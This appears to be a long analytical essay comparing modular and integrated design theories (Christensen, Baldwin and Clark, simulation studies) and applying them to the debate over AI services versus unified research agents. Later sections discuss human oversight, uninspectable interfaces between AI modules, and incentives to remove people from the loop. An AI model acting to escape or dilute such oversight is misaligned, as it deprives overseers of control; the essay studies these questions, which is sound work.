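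The car industry was a harder test of the claim. By 2004, carmakers were buying whole subsystems, such as a complete rolling chassis or interior, from a few large suppliers. General Motors and Ford had spun off their parts divisions as Delphi and Visteon. Christensen thought they had repeated IBM's mistake. He admitted that the suppliers were not yet clearly more profitable than the carmakers, but he expected them to be within a few years. Delphi went bankrupt in 2005, and Visteon and General Motors did in 2009. The profits had not moved to the suppliers as he predicted, though they hadn't simply stayed with the carmakers either.

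MacDuffie (2013) offers one reason such forecasts go wrong. When a company hands work to a supplier, the two have to keep coordinating, and they may discover unexpected dependencies as they do. The company may then take back some of the design or production. MacDuffie concludes that the breakup of an integrated industry is rarely final.

### Evidence from computers

The 2002 paper derives its model from assumptions about customers and technology. According to Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong*, the paper then considers disk drives, personal computers, microprocessors, software and mortgage banking. These cases illustrate the model but can't be used to estimate how often it holds.

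IBM's dominance of mainframes, including its 95% share of profits, is better evidence for Christensen's claim about integrated firms than for his claim about interdependent products. From the mid-1960s, IBM's main product line was the modular System/360, but IBM still made most of the modules itself.

Personal computers only partly fit the theory. Christensen described Apple's early Macintosh as much better than IBM's machines, which were harder to use and often crashed because their open design was "prematurely modular". Once both were good enough, he said, the industry became modular and Apple was left with a niche. But Ben Thompson, the analyst who writes Stratechery, points out that modular Windows computers dominated the first 30 years of the market and that the integrated Mac now leads among consumers, which is the reverse of the order the theory would suggest.

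Christensen could reply that the early buyers were less demanding than they seem. Thompson cites the analyst Benedict Evans's estimate that companies bought about 75% of personal computers in the 1990s. These companies wanted hundreds of identical machines at a low price, and most of their staff used only one or two programs. A clumsy modular computer may have been good enough for them from the start. This reply saves the theory only by inferring customers' needs from what they bought.

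### Disk drives and the modularity trap

Christensen first studied disk drives, an industry where companies and technologies came and went quickly. In *How Can Great Firms Fail?*, the opening chapter of *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he reports that of the 17 firms making disk drives in 1976, all but IBM's operation had failed or been acquired by 1995. Another 129 firms entered the industry during that period, and 109 of them failed.

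*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) summarises Christensen's findings on which firms led each change in disk drives. Established firms usually led when an innovation gave customers more of what they already valued, such as storage capacity. New firms led when drives became smaller, lighter and more rugged but performed worse by the old measures. Christensen found this pattern across several generations of drives, and it is evidence for disruption, his theory of how simpler and cheaper products displace established ones. But a small drive can be as interdependent as a large one, so the pattern doesn't show whether modular drives replaced integrated ones.

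Henry Chesbrough and Ken Kusunoki examined that question in *The Modularity Trap* (2001). Disk-drive makers had been able to buy their heads, the parts that read and write data, from specialist suppliers. In the 1990s the industry moved to magneto-resistive heads, which could read much more densely packed data. These worked well only if engineers designed them together with the disk surface and the electronics, so the interface was no longer predictable. Companies organised around buying standard parts had lost the knowledge to do this. They had to become more integrated again or fall behind firms such as IBM that had kept that knowledge.

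Chesbrough (2005), in *Towards a Dynamics of Modularity*, adds that such companies struggle to adapt and that their past choices can make the trap worse. For example, a firm that has dismissed its head designers can't easily judge what it is missing.

The trap supports part of Christensen's theory, since integration became valuable again when the parts started to interact in unpredictable ways. But it contradicts the idea that an industry becomes modular once and stays that way. Integration regained its value because a new component had changed how the parts depended on each other, not because customers had become more demanding. Shimano's bicycle drive train, the subject of Fixson and Park's *The Power of Integrality*, is a similar case.

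### The iPhone

Christensen's best-known failed forecasts concern Apple. Thompson collected three of them in 2013. In 2006, Christensen predicted that Apple's lead in music players would not last, because standard interfaces would emerge as the technology matured. In 2007, he predicted that the iPhone would have limited success. In 2012, he observed that Android phones were growing much faster than the iPhone, and worried that "modularity will do its work on Apple".

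Christensen's 2007 forecast had little to do with modularity. He classed the iPhone as a better phone, which gave established makers such as Nokia a strong reason to fight back, and he expected them to win. He later accepted that he had been wrong and explained that the iPhone was really a new kind of computer. His 2012 forecast did rest on the modularity claim. He had seen modular personal computers reduce Apple to a minor player and thought modular phones might do the same, but they didn't. In Stratechery's *Beyond Disruption*, written eight years after the iPhone's launch, Thompson judged the iPhone stronger than ever.

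Thompson's explanation is that Christensen drew his theory from business purchases. The theory assumes that buyers weigh costs and benefits consistently, that people can measure every attribute that matters, and that modular products can become good enough on all of them. A manager who buys software for a company may come close to buying this way, comparing features and prices for a product that other people will use. But consumers use what they buy, and some will pay extra for a product that feels better, even if they can't say exactly why. Thompson argues that no product can be too pleasant to use. He adds that every successful games console has had a closed, integrated design.

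Every's *Disrupting Disruption Pt. 2* replies that nobody values anything infinitely. Hardly anyone would pay $10,000 for an iPhone, even one with ten times the speed, storage and screen resolution. The article's simpler explanation for Apple's success is that phones are not yet good enough. Batteries run down, storage fills up, and photographs could look better. As long as that is true, Christensen's theory predicts that an integrated product will do well.

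Horace Dediu, who runs the industry-analysis site Asymco, had made the same case there before the outcome was known. In *Law of conservation of modularity*, he used Christensen's own reasoning to argue that smartphones still fell short and would continue to need an integrated design. In his 2004 talk, Christensen expected ordinary mobile phones to become modular because they already had more than enough features, but thought that the BlackBerry, a handheld email device, needed an integrated design because it was not yet good enough. The smartphone combined the two products, so the theory could support either forecast.

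The failed forecast may therefore reflect a wrong judgment about the performance gap rather than a flaw in the theory. But if the continued success of an integrated product is enough to show that a gap remains, no sales figures could count against the theory. Its users need a measure of the gap that doesn't depend on which design sells better.

Christensen's account of overshooting suggests a test. When customers have enough of something, companies can no longer charge more for improving it. If buyers still pay extra for a better camera or a longer battery life, phones still fall short of what those buyers want, whoever makes them. Thompson would expect some consumers to stay willing to pay extra indefinitely, because their expectations rise with each improvement. In the chip example, their needs would grow as fast as supply. Every's reply implies that this willingness will eventually fade.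 The two sides agree about the iPhone's success so far and differ only in what they predict about later prices.

Another part of Thompson's criticism fits within Christensen's theory. If people can't measure how a phone feels to use, they can't specify that feel or check that a supplier has delivered it. The interface then fails the verifiability condition, and the theory gives no reason to expect modular suppliers to match an integrated maker on that attribute. Thompson presents his criticisms as ways to improve the theory.

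The Christensen Institute now makes the weaker claim that the choice between a modular and an interdependent design predicts how quickly customers will adopt a product but doesn't determine whether they will. This is consistent with the iPhone's survival, but it is less useful for predicting which design will win.

### How often the theory holds

The largest check on Christensen's cases concerns disruption. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, King and Baatartogtokh took 77 cases from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *The Innovator's Solution* and surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each. They asked whether each case showed four elements of the theory, and didn't mention disruption until the end of the interview to avoid influencing the answers.

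| Element of the theory | Cases in which experts doubted it |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) |
| They overshot what customers needed | 60 (78%) |
| They were capable of responding to the new competitor | 30 (39%) |
| They floundered as a result of the disruption | 29 (38%) |

Only seven cases (9%) showed all four. Christensen chose the cases himself as examples, so a random sample of industries would probably have fitted even less well.

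Few of the cases depend on whether a product was modular, so the study doesn't test that claim as a whole. But the second row is relevant because, on Christensen's account, overshooting should make customers accept a modular product. One medical expert in the study, asked whether surgery had overshot patients' needs, wondered whether that would mean too little risk of death. King and Baatartogtokh had expected to find overshooting in computing at least, but their experts thought it infrequent even there. For example, as local computer networks became faster, customers found uses for the extra capacity.

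These answers are judgments, and King and Baatartogtokh accept that some may be wrong. The question may also have been too broad. Christensen's theory requires overshooting only in some tier of the market, and an expert who considers customers in general could miss a group at the bottom that already has more performance than it needs. Even so, 60 out of 77 is a large share, so it is hard to defend the claim that performance "almost always" outgrows needs.

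King and Baatartogtokh examined the cases one by one because Christensen had argued that statistical studies use measures too crude to capture his theory. In 2018, Christensen and his co-authors complained that later research had seldom engaged with the theory's main arguments. They found 1,024 academic articles that cited its founding works between 1993 and 2016, many only in passing.

Direct statistical evidence on modularity is even scarcer. The closest study, by Leo, examines firms that use an industry's standard modular design. Leo hypothesizes that these firms will stay more integrated than the design requires if their customers demand high performance or reliability, as Christensen's theory would suggest. Leo applies logit regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to data on many firms at one point in time. Such data can show whether firms with demanding customers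 tend to be more integrated, but not whether an industry becomes modular after its performance gap closes.

Broader research on when innovation favours integrated firms doesn't fill the gap. Wolter and Veloso, in *The Effects of Innovation on Vertical Structure*, describe the evidence as ambiguous and argue that much of the conflict comes from treating all innovations alike. An improvement to one component and a change in how the components fit together may have opposite effects on whether firms integrate.

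No published statistical test appears to cover the full sequence, from integrated designs while performance falls short to modular ones once it is good enough. Such a test would have to follow several industries over time and measure the gap between product performance and what each tier of customers needs, before the outcome was known. It would also have to record product architecture separately from firm boundaries, because the mainframe case shows that the two can differ. Until then, the claim rests on a plausible mechanism and selected cases, some of which have since developed contrary to it.

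## Why the two theories disagree about early, uncertain technologies

In the MIT Sloan Management Review interview *Designing Organizations Around Technology*, Baldwin said that modularity becomes more valuable when things change rapidly. This follows from her option theory. The freedom to reject bad results is worth most when results vary most, and results are hardest to predict when a technology is new. First attempts are also usually poor, and Clark and Baldwin point out that modular designs let designers replace them with better solutions later.

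Christensen's theory leads to the opposite advice. A new product usually falls well short of what customers need, so its maker can't accept the loss of performance that comes with standard interfaces. Integrated designs should therefore win at first.

Both arguments apply to automated AI research because it is still young. Nobody can predict how much a new way of choosing experiments will help, so option theory favours separate services that developers can swap one at a time. But Christensen's theory favours a single agent, with all its parts tuned together, wherever the results still fall short of what a laboratory needs.

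### What early designers don't know

One way to reconcile the theories is to consider what designers know. Baldwin herself warns against premature modularisation, which means dividing a system before anyone understands how its parts depend on each other. Unnoticed dependencies can then make the whole system fail. She thinks designers of new systems in particular have to weigh this risk against the value of mixing and matching parts. A new technology may offer the most valuable options before anyone knows where to divide it.

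A bad division into modules is also hard to undo. Pil and Cohen note in *Modularity* that a firm's choice of modules and interfaces binds it for a long time, because it can't keep redrawing the boundaries as it learns. They report that the usual advice is to modularise products the firm already understands fairly well.

IBM's System/360 fits this advice. Its architects could learn from earlier computers, and the modular system began with very integrated work. According to The Innovation Show, IBM put a group of engineers in a Connecticut motel and told them to stay there until they had solved the problem of incompatible machines.

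In this reconciliation, integrated designs come first and modular ones later, as in Christensen's theory, but the change comes when engineers understand the product rather than when it performs well enough for customers. Christensen's theory already includes part of this idea, since one of his conditions for a modular interface is that the parts interact predictably.

Engineers can also lose this understanding. *Limits to Modularity* (Ernst, 2004) draws on interviews at 60 companies and 15 research institutions involved in chip design. Shared design rules had allowed some firms to design chips and others to manufacture them. Then engineers moved to much smaller circuits and began to put whole systems on one chip, and the parts interacted in ways that the rules no longer covered. Checking that a design would work came to take 60–70% of hardware design time. A technology's age is therefore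 a poor guide to how well anyone understands its latest version.

### Too many modules or too few

Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation gives an idea of how much performance a firm loses by dividing its decisions into the wrong modules. The simulated firm makes 30 decisions, each with two options, and the decisions form five true modules of six. Each decision's contribution to performance depends on other decisions in its module and, in a few cases, on one in another module. Each contribution is a random number between 0 and 1, and the firm's performance is the average of all 30.

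The firm's designers don't know the true modules. They divide the decisions into equal groups, anywhere from one group of 30 to 30 groups of one, and give each group to a team. In every period, each team considers reversing one of its decisions and does so if its own group would perform better, regardless of the effect on other groups.

Performance starts at about 0.50. After 100 periods, average performance over 100 runs is 0.680 for firms with the five true modules and 0.663 for firms with a single group. Firms with 30 groups stop improving after about ten periods, and their performance then fluctuates between 0.565 and 0.575.

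The single team is slow because it tries one change per period, while five teams try five. But it keeps improving, and by period 1,000 it reaches 0.685, slightly above the level at which the five-module firms levelled off. When there are too many teams, each overlooks how its decisions affect the others. If a team responsible for six decisions splits into two teams of three, each new team considers how a decision interacts with two others instead of five. It therefore accepts changes that help its own group of decisions but harm the other team's. The other team then reacts, and the firm keeps undoing its own progress.

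Small errors in the number of groups did little damage. Firms with three or six groups did not perform significantly differently from firms with the true five, even though six groups of five cut across every true module.

Ethiraj and Levinthal also let ten firms copy modules from each other whenever a rival's version performed better. When firms improved only by copying, dividing too finely did less harm than dividing too coarsely, because small modules let a firm take a rival's good decisions without its bad ones. Baldwin and Clark describe this advantage in terms of options. Once the teams also made changes of their own, the earlier result returned. Firms with five modules reached 0.718, while those with 15 or 30 improved only a little on their starting point.

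In this last version, each module above the true number lowered performance by about 0.0075, and each module below it lowered performance by about 0.0059. These penalties are similar, but if the true number is five, designers can have at most four modules too few and as many as 25 too many. That is a good reason for designers who don't know the structure to start with larger modules.

### Quick gains and dead ends

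The placement of boundaries matters as well as their number. Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2004), in *The Value and Costs of Modularity*, give an example with three components, each of which can be 0 or 1. The eight possible designs rank as follows:

| Design | 100 | 010 | 110 | 011 | 001 | 000 | 111 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose a firm starts at 001, changes one component at a time and keeps only improvements. It moves to 011, then to 010, and stops there, because any single change from 010 makes the design worse. To reach 100, it has to change the first two components together, which a team responsible for both can do. A firm that pairs the second component with the third, or the first with the third, has the same number of modules but can't get from 010 to 100.

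Brusoni and colleagues then ran a larger simulation, in which three populations of 100 agents searched for the best combination of 40 binary features. The problem's true modules contained five features each. One population changed a single feature at a time, another worked on modules of five, and the third worked on modules of ten. After 10,000 steps, every agent using modules of five had found the best of about a trillion possible combinations, and no other agent had. The single-feature agents were stuck on inferior designs, while those using modules of ten were still improving slowly.

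In the first few hundred steps, however, the single-feature agents were well ahead. When Brusoni and colleagues replaced the 20 worst agents every 50 steps with new ones that used the best agents' methods, the single-feature agents came to dominate, because agents that divided the problem correctly didn't have time to show their advantage. By the same reasoning, narrow research services could take the market from a more integrated system because they improved sooner, even if they would never match what the integrated system could eventually do.

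The two simulations differ on what happens when there are too many modules. Ethiraj and Levinthal's firms keep making changes without progress, while Brusoni and colleagues' agents improve quickly and then stop improving. One important difference is the test for accepting a change. Ethiraj and Levinthal's teams consider only the effect on their own module, whereas Brusoni and colleagues' agents reject any change that makes the whole system worse, so its performance never falls.

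Fang and Kim (2018), in *The power and limits of modularity*, replicated both kinds of model to find out what explained their results. They advise managers who don't know whether their modules fit the task to try several changes at once within one module, and to have someone responsible for the whole organisation judge the result. For automated research, this would mean testing a new data-preparation service by the quality of the finished project as well as the service's own score. Such tests are safer but cost more, and in Baldwin and Clark's formula costlier trials lower the value of a module's options, so modularity is less valuable when the dependencies are unknown, even if nothing goes wrong.

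### Three meanings of uncertainty

Brusoni and colleagues also challenge the option theory directly. In another simulation, they used 1,000 independent features, which should be ideal for modular search. At every step they moved all the agents to a new random design, as if the world had changed and their old work had lost its value. Some agents could change one feature, and others could change any number at once. Large changes were more likely to help from a poor starting point than from a good one, and they helped by much more than changing a single feature could. Brusoni and colleagues concluded that modular search does badly in highly volatile conditions, contrary to Baldwin and Clark. The published version, *The value and costs of modularity* (Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues, 2007), says that modular search is inefficient in the long run.

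This result depends heavily on the modular agents changing only one feature per step. Assume the features' values are random numbers between 0 and 1. If 1,000 teams each tried the other setting of their own feature and kept the better one, the average would rise from about 0.50 to about 0.67 in a single step, because the larger of two such numbers is two-thirds on average. A new random design would still average about 0.50. Parallel work is one of the main reasons for having modules, so a simulation without it can't settle whether modules suit a volatile world. It does show that a firm limited to small changes recovers slowly when its design loses its value.

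"Uncertainty" also means something different in each argument. Baldwin and Clark's sigma measures how widely the results of a redesign vary, whereas uncertainty in Brusoni and colleagues' simulation means that the value of existing designs changes.

*On the strategic use of product modularity for market entry* (Arrieta, Fontana and Brusoni, 2023) examines uncertainty about which technical standard will win, using the case of local computer networks in the 1990s. A firm could sell a common chassis with a separate plug-in module for each standard. If N standards are equally likely to win, supporting one more is worthwhile when it costs less than (e + s)/N, where e is the advantage of backing the winner early and s is the cost of switching to it later. With five standards, an e of $60 million and an s of $40 million, the firm should pay up to $20 million for each further module. The model predicts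 that firms will more often enter with modular products early on, and with integral ones once a standard has won.

That is the reverse of Christensen's order, but Arrieta and colleagues assume that a product's architecture affects only its development cost. In their model, an integral product performs no better than a modular one, so Christensen's reason for expecting integration doesn't apply. The firm also knows exactly where to put the interface, because all the uncertainty is in the plug-in. Early modularity is much safer then than when nobody knows which parts will affect each other.

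### Evidence from patents and firms

Simulations can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson looked for the same trade-off in patents. They measured an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it, and estimated how interdependent its components were from how readily inventors had combined similar ones before. According to Ethiraj and Levinthal's summary, intermediate levels of modularity tend to produce the most useful inventions.

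This agrees with the simulations. New combinations offer little gain if components hardly interact, and if everything interacts, inventors find it hard to improve one thing without spoiling another. But the result is a correlation, and citations are a rough measure of usefulness. Patents also leave out failed attempts, which one would need to see to tell how risky highly interdependent designs are.

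Company histories show both sides of the trade-off. Brusoni and colleagues describe how Rolls-Royce launched a relatively modular three-shaft aircraft engine in the early 1970s and stretched the design from 42,000 to 115,000 pounds of thrust. Two rival two-shaft engines reached their limits at 56,000 and 64,500 pounds, and their makers had to develop new families. Rolls-Royce gained from modularity within an architecture it knew well.

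Fujitsu and Ericsson show that a firm can divide work into modules without losing its knowledge of how they interact. Fujitsu bought disk-drive parts from outside suppliers, as did the firms that fell into the modularity trap when magneto-resistive heads arrived. Unlike those firms, it had kept investing in research on the whole drive and its materials, and it managed the change successfully. Ericsson, the leading maker of mobile phone systems in the 1990s, also adopted a modular approach but kept the ability to design an entire system. Brusoni and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases can't show how often such a strategy works.

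### A break-even calculation

The four-component computer described earlier shows how these effects combine. Redesigning it had an expected value of $15 with an integral design and $40 with a modular one. Those figures leave out the benefit of parts that fit each other better. Suppose this fit makes every version of the integral computer, old or new, worth a fixed bonus more than its modular counterpart. The integral design is then the better choice if the bonus is more than $25. If the company gets the bonus only when it adopts the new design, the bonus has to exceed about $36, because the company rejects the integral redesign in five cases out of 16.

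The break-even point rises with uncertainty. If each component can gain or lose twice as much, both expected values double and the fixed bonus has to exceed $50. In general, the bonus has to exceed 1.25 times the spread, which is the amount each component may gain or lose. Christensen expects the bonus to be large in a young technology, and Baldwin and Clark expect the spread to be large. Both can be right, in which case the outcome depends on whether the bonus exceeds that threshold.

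Poor knowledge of the dependencies lowers the value of the modular design. Suppose there is no bonus for integration, but the new modules clash with probability p. If they clash, the company gains nothing from the redesign and spends $60 on repairs. The modular design is then worth 40(1 − p) − 60p, or 40 − 100p, dollars. This is less than $15 if p is above 25%, so a hidden clash can cancel the advantage of modularity even when it is unlikely.

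Christensen's theory also needs a limit on what customers will pay for. Suppose the modules don't clash and the fixed bonus is $40, so that integration wins by $55 to $40. Now let customers pay for improvements over the old modular computer only up to a certain amount:

| Most that customers pay for extra performance | Value of integral design | Value of modular design | Integral design's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
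| No limit | $55.00 | $40.00 | $15.00 |
| $40 | $40.00 | $32.50 | $7.50 |
| $20 | $20.00 | $18.75 | $1.25 |
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the modular computer costs $5 less to make, it loses in the top two rows and wins in the bottom two, as Christensen predicts. But the limit also reduces the value of modular design from $40 to nothing, because picking the best version of each part adds no value when customers won't pay for a better computer. In the bottom row, the modular design wins only because it is cheaper. It might also win by arriving sooner or suiting unusual needs, and designers could have valuable options on those qualities, but not on performance.

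Baldwin and Clark argue that modular products win because they improve faster, which matters only while customers will pay for improvement, whereas Christensen argues that they win because customers have stopped paying for it. System/360 supports Baldwin and Clark's explanation, since Christensen used mainframes as an example of a product that fell short of customers' needs, yet IBM's modular line succeeded. If narrow AI services displaced research agents, prices could help show why. Christensen's theory would not easily explain the change if buyers still paid extra for better research.

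### Four quantities to estimate

To predict which design will win, a forecaster needs estimates of four quantities:

| Quantity | When it favours modular designs | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of outcomes | Results vary widely, and the parts vary independently | Test several versions of one part while keeping the rest fixed |
| Loss at interfaces | Parts designed separately perform almost as well together as parts designed jointly | Compare the best system of each kind, built with the same resources |
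| Knowledge of dependencies | Designers can predict how a change to one part will affect the others | Count how often a change that passes its own module's tests makes the whole system worse |
| Remaining demand for performance | Customers won't pay much for further improvement, and the modular design is cheaper or more flexible | Observe how much more customers pay for better results |

A forecaster has to estimate how interdependent the parts of the work are and how much customers still want better performance, for a particular task and group of customers. One data filter may be easy to swap for another, while the choice of a research question depends on everything else in the project. A buyer who is satisfied with routine experiments may still pay a great deal for a better research question.

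## The dispute between AI services and unified research agents

Drexler published his report in January 2019, and by the end of February at least four readers had written detailed replies. Three of them doubted that separate services could keep up with a unified agent. The fourth thought the other three were ignoring what economists know about firms. Much of their disagreement is over the four quantities above. But most of them had in mind a self-improving AGI agent, and some of their arguments apply less well to an agent that only carries out research projects.

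### Research as a set of separable tasks

Drexler begins by observing that AI systems are products of research and development, which consists of tasks that people can inspect one by one, rearrange and hand over to machines. If AI will eventually do any task that people do, it will also do the tasks that make up AI research. He therefore expects research to speed up step by step, as programs take over more of these tasks and the improved technology goes into the next programs. This process doesn't require any program to rewrite itself.

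Drexler argues that AI research tasks such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips are loosely coupled, and that none of them needs a system that can do everything. A self-improving agent would have to do all the same work internally. Putting the work inside one agent doesn't make it simpler, he argues, and requiring tight integration makes the agent harder to build. Separate services can also compete, with several proposing designs while others look for flaws.

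A system would have to be good at developing AI before it could improve itself into something dangerous. Its developers could use that skill in their ordinary research, where they can test and replace each component, and would have no strong reason to confine it to a self-contained agent.

In a 2018 talk, Drexler recalled a senior person at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, telling him that the labour-intensive work of choosing hyperparameters would require human judgment. Hyperparameters are the settings that govern how a network trains. DeepMind researchers then published a method that chose them better than people did.

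His more recent essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, describes the same process as already under way. Researchers once derived the formulas needed to train each new kind of network by hand. The software library Theano automated this and opened the field to many more people. Better methods of choosing hyperparameters often reduce the computation needed for the search tenfold or more compared with trying every combination on a grid. Drexler says removing one bottleneck brings only a small gain, while removing all of them would be a revolution. Baldwin calls this kind of production a step process, in which every step is essential and the slowest limits the whole.

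Drexler gives good reasons to doubt that a single agent will do all of AI development, but much weaker reasons to doubt that agents will do whole projects. Each of the four examples is a whole field of work, and an agent that carried out projects on training algorithms, from the question to the conclusion, would be just one service in his scheme. Chip design may have little to do with benchmark design, but that is almost no evidence that the data, code and interpretation within one project can be separated.

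### Why firms rarely become one large lump

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson compares the fear of one all-powerful AI with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end with a few enormous firms running everything. Most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow that large.

Hanson expects AI services to follow the same pattern as firms choosing between making something and buying it. A firm does better to make something itself if the work needs tight coordination with the firm's main decisions, or if it would be hard to write a useful contract with an outside supplier. Otherwise, smaller units tend to be more efficient. Hanson adds that beginners typically overestimate how easy it is to build large software systems without internal structure, and that even the best machine-learning systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure.

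Hanson's two exceptions are close to the cases where Christensen's conditions for a modular interface fail. Parts that need tight coordination are interdependent, and a contract is hard to write when nobody can specify or verify what the supplier should deliver. The industry theories therefore support Hanson's rule. But the rule can't settle the dispute, because Drexler's critics claim that AI work is one of the exceptions.

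The comparison with firms also has limits. A large firm has to supervise thousands of employees with their own interests, while copies of one model might be easier to coordinate. The boundaries of firms can differ from those of AI systems, so an industry of small firms could still sell unified research agents.

Hanson concludes that if large AI firms are dangerous, governments should first remove the other things that make technology firms large, such as regulations with high fixed costs and taxes that apply to trade between firms but not within them. This conclusion holds whichever side of the dispute is right.

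### End-to-end learning

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in his summary of Drexler's report that machine learning had been moving away from systems built from separate parts. Engineers used to build image recognition programs in stages, with one stage to find edges, another to describe shapes and a third to name the object. In end-to-end learning, they train a single network on images and correct answers, and training determines the steps in between. By 2019 this approach had overtaken structured designs in image recognition and language processing, and Shah thought robotics was going the same way.

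Shah agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured designs tend to be available sooner and need less computing. But he expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. This reverses Christensen's order, in which integrated products come first. The cause is also different, since Shah argued that designs change because developers eventually become able to optimise everything together.

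Baldwin and Clark's formula partly agrees with Shah, because cheaper trials lower the ratio of a modular system's value to an integral one's.

The formula doesn't explain why training one large network works so well. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, a single team improved slowly because it tried one change per period. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, calculates how a small change to each adjustable number in the network would affect the final score, then adjusts all of them together, even if there are a billion. This avoids the slowness of a single team. Because each adjustment takes account of the whole system's performance, it also avoids the conflicts that arise when many teams each improve their own part.

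Gradient descent by itself favours integration in machine learning. Neither industry theory allows for such a method, because both assume that people design and test parts and that larger blocks take more effort to improve.

The method needs a score that responds smoothly to small changes, though, and research projects have no such score. Nobody can calculate how a slightly different question would have changed the conclusion. Developers can instead use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. But when the reward comes only at the end of a project, each attempt requires real experiments and produces only one reward for a long series of decisions.

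Drexler sees no conflict between end-to-end training and services, because developers can train a service end to end. In his talk, he questioned whether end-to-end training could produce broad competence. He asked what the reward would be for a single system meant to learn organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would call that one task. Language models have since learned both chemistry and Greek through the single objective of predicting text, although controlling robots requires more than text.

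The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey took a middle position in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019). He wrote that modularity normally makes software easier to develop but seems less important for machine learning, where systems often relearn things that another component could have handled. However, most of the code in a working AI product is conventional software. He proposed self-driving cars as a test. The driving software should combine more than ten separately trained modules if Drexler was right, and fewer if he was wrong. McCluskey searched briefly and found no clear answer.

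People can check a count, but the threshold of ten is arbitrary. A better test would be to replace several modules with one network, keep the data and computing the same, and see how the car's driving changes.

### Interfaces that people can understand

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the services model with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

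His example of a task that doesn't divide is the essay he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, that changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Interpreting an experiment is often similar, because a researcher who notices an odd result may draw on things nobody thought to record in the results file.

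Ngo expects that advanced AI may have modules, but that people won't be able to choose or understand the best ones. Neural networks have already done better with learned internal representations than with ones people designed. He points out that if any useful computation counts as a service, then each lobe of the brain is a service, and the label is no evidence of safety. Drexler's approach depends on each service having a specific job that people know.

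Drexler writes in a section heading that AI systems trained on seemingly indivisible tasks learn to divide labour. Ngo could accept this, because it leaves open whether people can understand what passes between the parts. McCluskey shared the worry that they might not. Readable protocols help people develop systems faster, but AI might work faster still with protocols that people can't follow.

Christensen's theory has a consequence that neither side discusses, which is that no outside supplier can build to an interface that nobody can specify. A system with such interfaces could have many modules, but they would all have to come from one developer. An overseer also could not inspect what the modules exchange. A company might therefore accept some loss of performance at interfaces to keep them readable for oversight, if it knew how large the loss was.

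Ngo also asks who would combine the services. Choosing the right ones for a new task and judging whether the result makes sense takes a broad understanding of the world. An overseer with that understanding and enough time to carry out long plans might be as dangerous as the agent it was meant to replace. Drexler replies that coordinating tools is itself a task, so the generality can come from the whole system. Ngo anticipated this reply, arguing that if the overseer also consists of bounded services, the same doubt about performance applies to them.

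Suppose one program chooses the research question, sends work to specialised services, reads the results and decides what to do next. The services are modular, but the program makes all the intermediate choices, so it is a research agent by any reasonable definition. Dividing the routine work among services moves the interdependent decisions into that program but doesn't remove them.

### People in the loop

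Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against a related proposal to build AI that only gives answers and let people decide what to do with them. The first objection, an economic one, is that people account for more of the delay in a process as AI speeds up the rest of it. If a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system, improving the software can at most double the system's speed.

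Suppose a research project takes 100 days and people spend ten of them checking plans and results. If AI does the other 90 days' work 20 times faster, the project takes 14.5 days, and checking takes up more than two-thirds of that. The project still takes at least ten days however fast the AI becomes.

People may eventually also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where players use chess programs during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

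These are good reasons to expect companies to remove people from routine handovers, but they don't favour integrated designs, because separate services can also pass files to each other with nobody in between. Drexler accepts that basic research can run without people approving each step, because its outputs are building blocks that don't act on the world directly. People can monitor it from outside. He wants people to keep making the slower strategic choices, where quality matters more than speed. Reading a log afterwards doesn't delay the project, but people then find mistakes only after they have happened.

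Whether companies will tolerate delays depends on how much they value speed. McCluskey considers an AI told to cure cancer. Drexler would have people divide this into narrower goals, with help from AI, and check each one. McCluskey guesses that the checks might delay a cure by anything from hours to months, and expects that most people would accept this to reduce the risk. He couldn't think of a realistic case in which the delay would give a strong incentive to use an agent instead, but he found the cancer example close enough to be "unsettling". AI companies that are racing each other might tolerate less delay than people waiting for a cure.

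### Choosing what to do next

Gwern's second objection is that systems that choose their own actions will also be more intelligent, because they can decide which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. Statisticians have long known, for example, that checking a trial's results as they arrive often lets them stop after a fraction of the observations that a fixed-size trial would need.

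The two interfaces in the toy research project removed this kind of choice. Whatever runs the experiments receives a finished task package and can't request more examples of the cases it finds hardest. The team could add a way to make such requests, but each addition would make the modules more interdependent.

Gwern includes tuning hyperparameters and searching for network architectures in a list of useful actions, and Drexler lists both as services. A program can evidently choose its own experiments and still have a bounded task. The two writers disagree about how far its choices should extend, and therefore about where to put the boundaries.

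Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent that only answers questions is a tool, so an agent can do everything a tool can and more. Merton's proof about separate and combined options has the same form but favours separate parts. The proofs favour different designs because each leaves out what the extra freedom requires. Separate parts need design rules, interfaces and tests, and Gwern acknowledges that an agent needs enough experience to learn when acting would be a mistake.

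### Foundation models

Many readers of Drexler's report pictured a separate program for each task. In *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that Google Translate and the Go-playing program AlphaGo were different AIs that nobody had a reason to combine. In the future he described, asking a service that ran presidential campaigns to design a rocket would be like asking Photoshop to run a spreadsheet.

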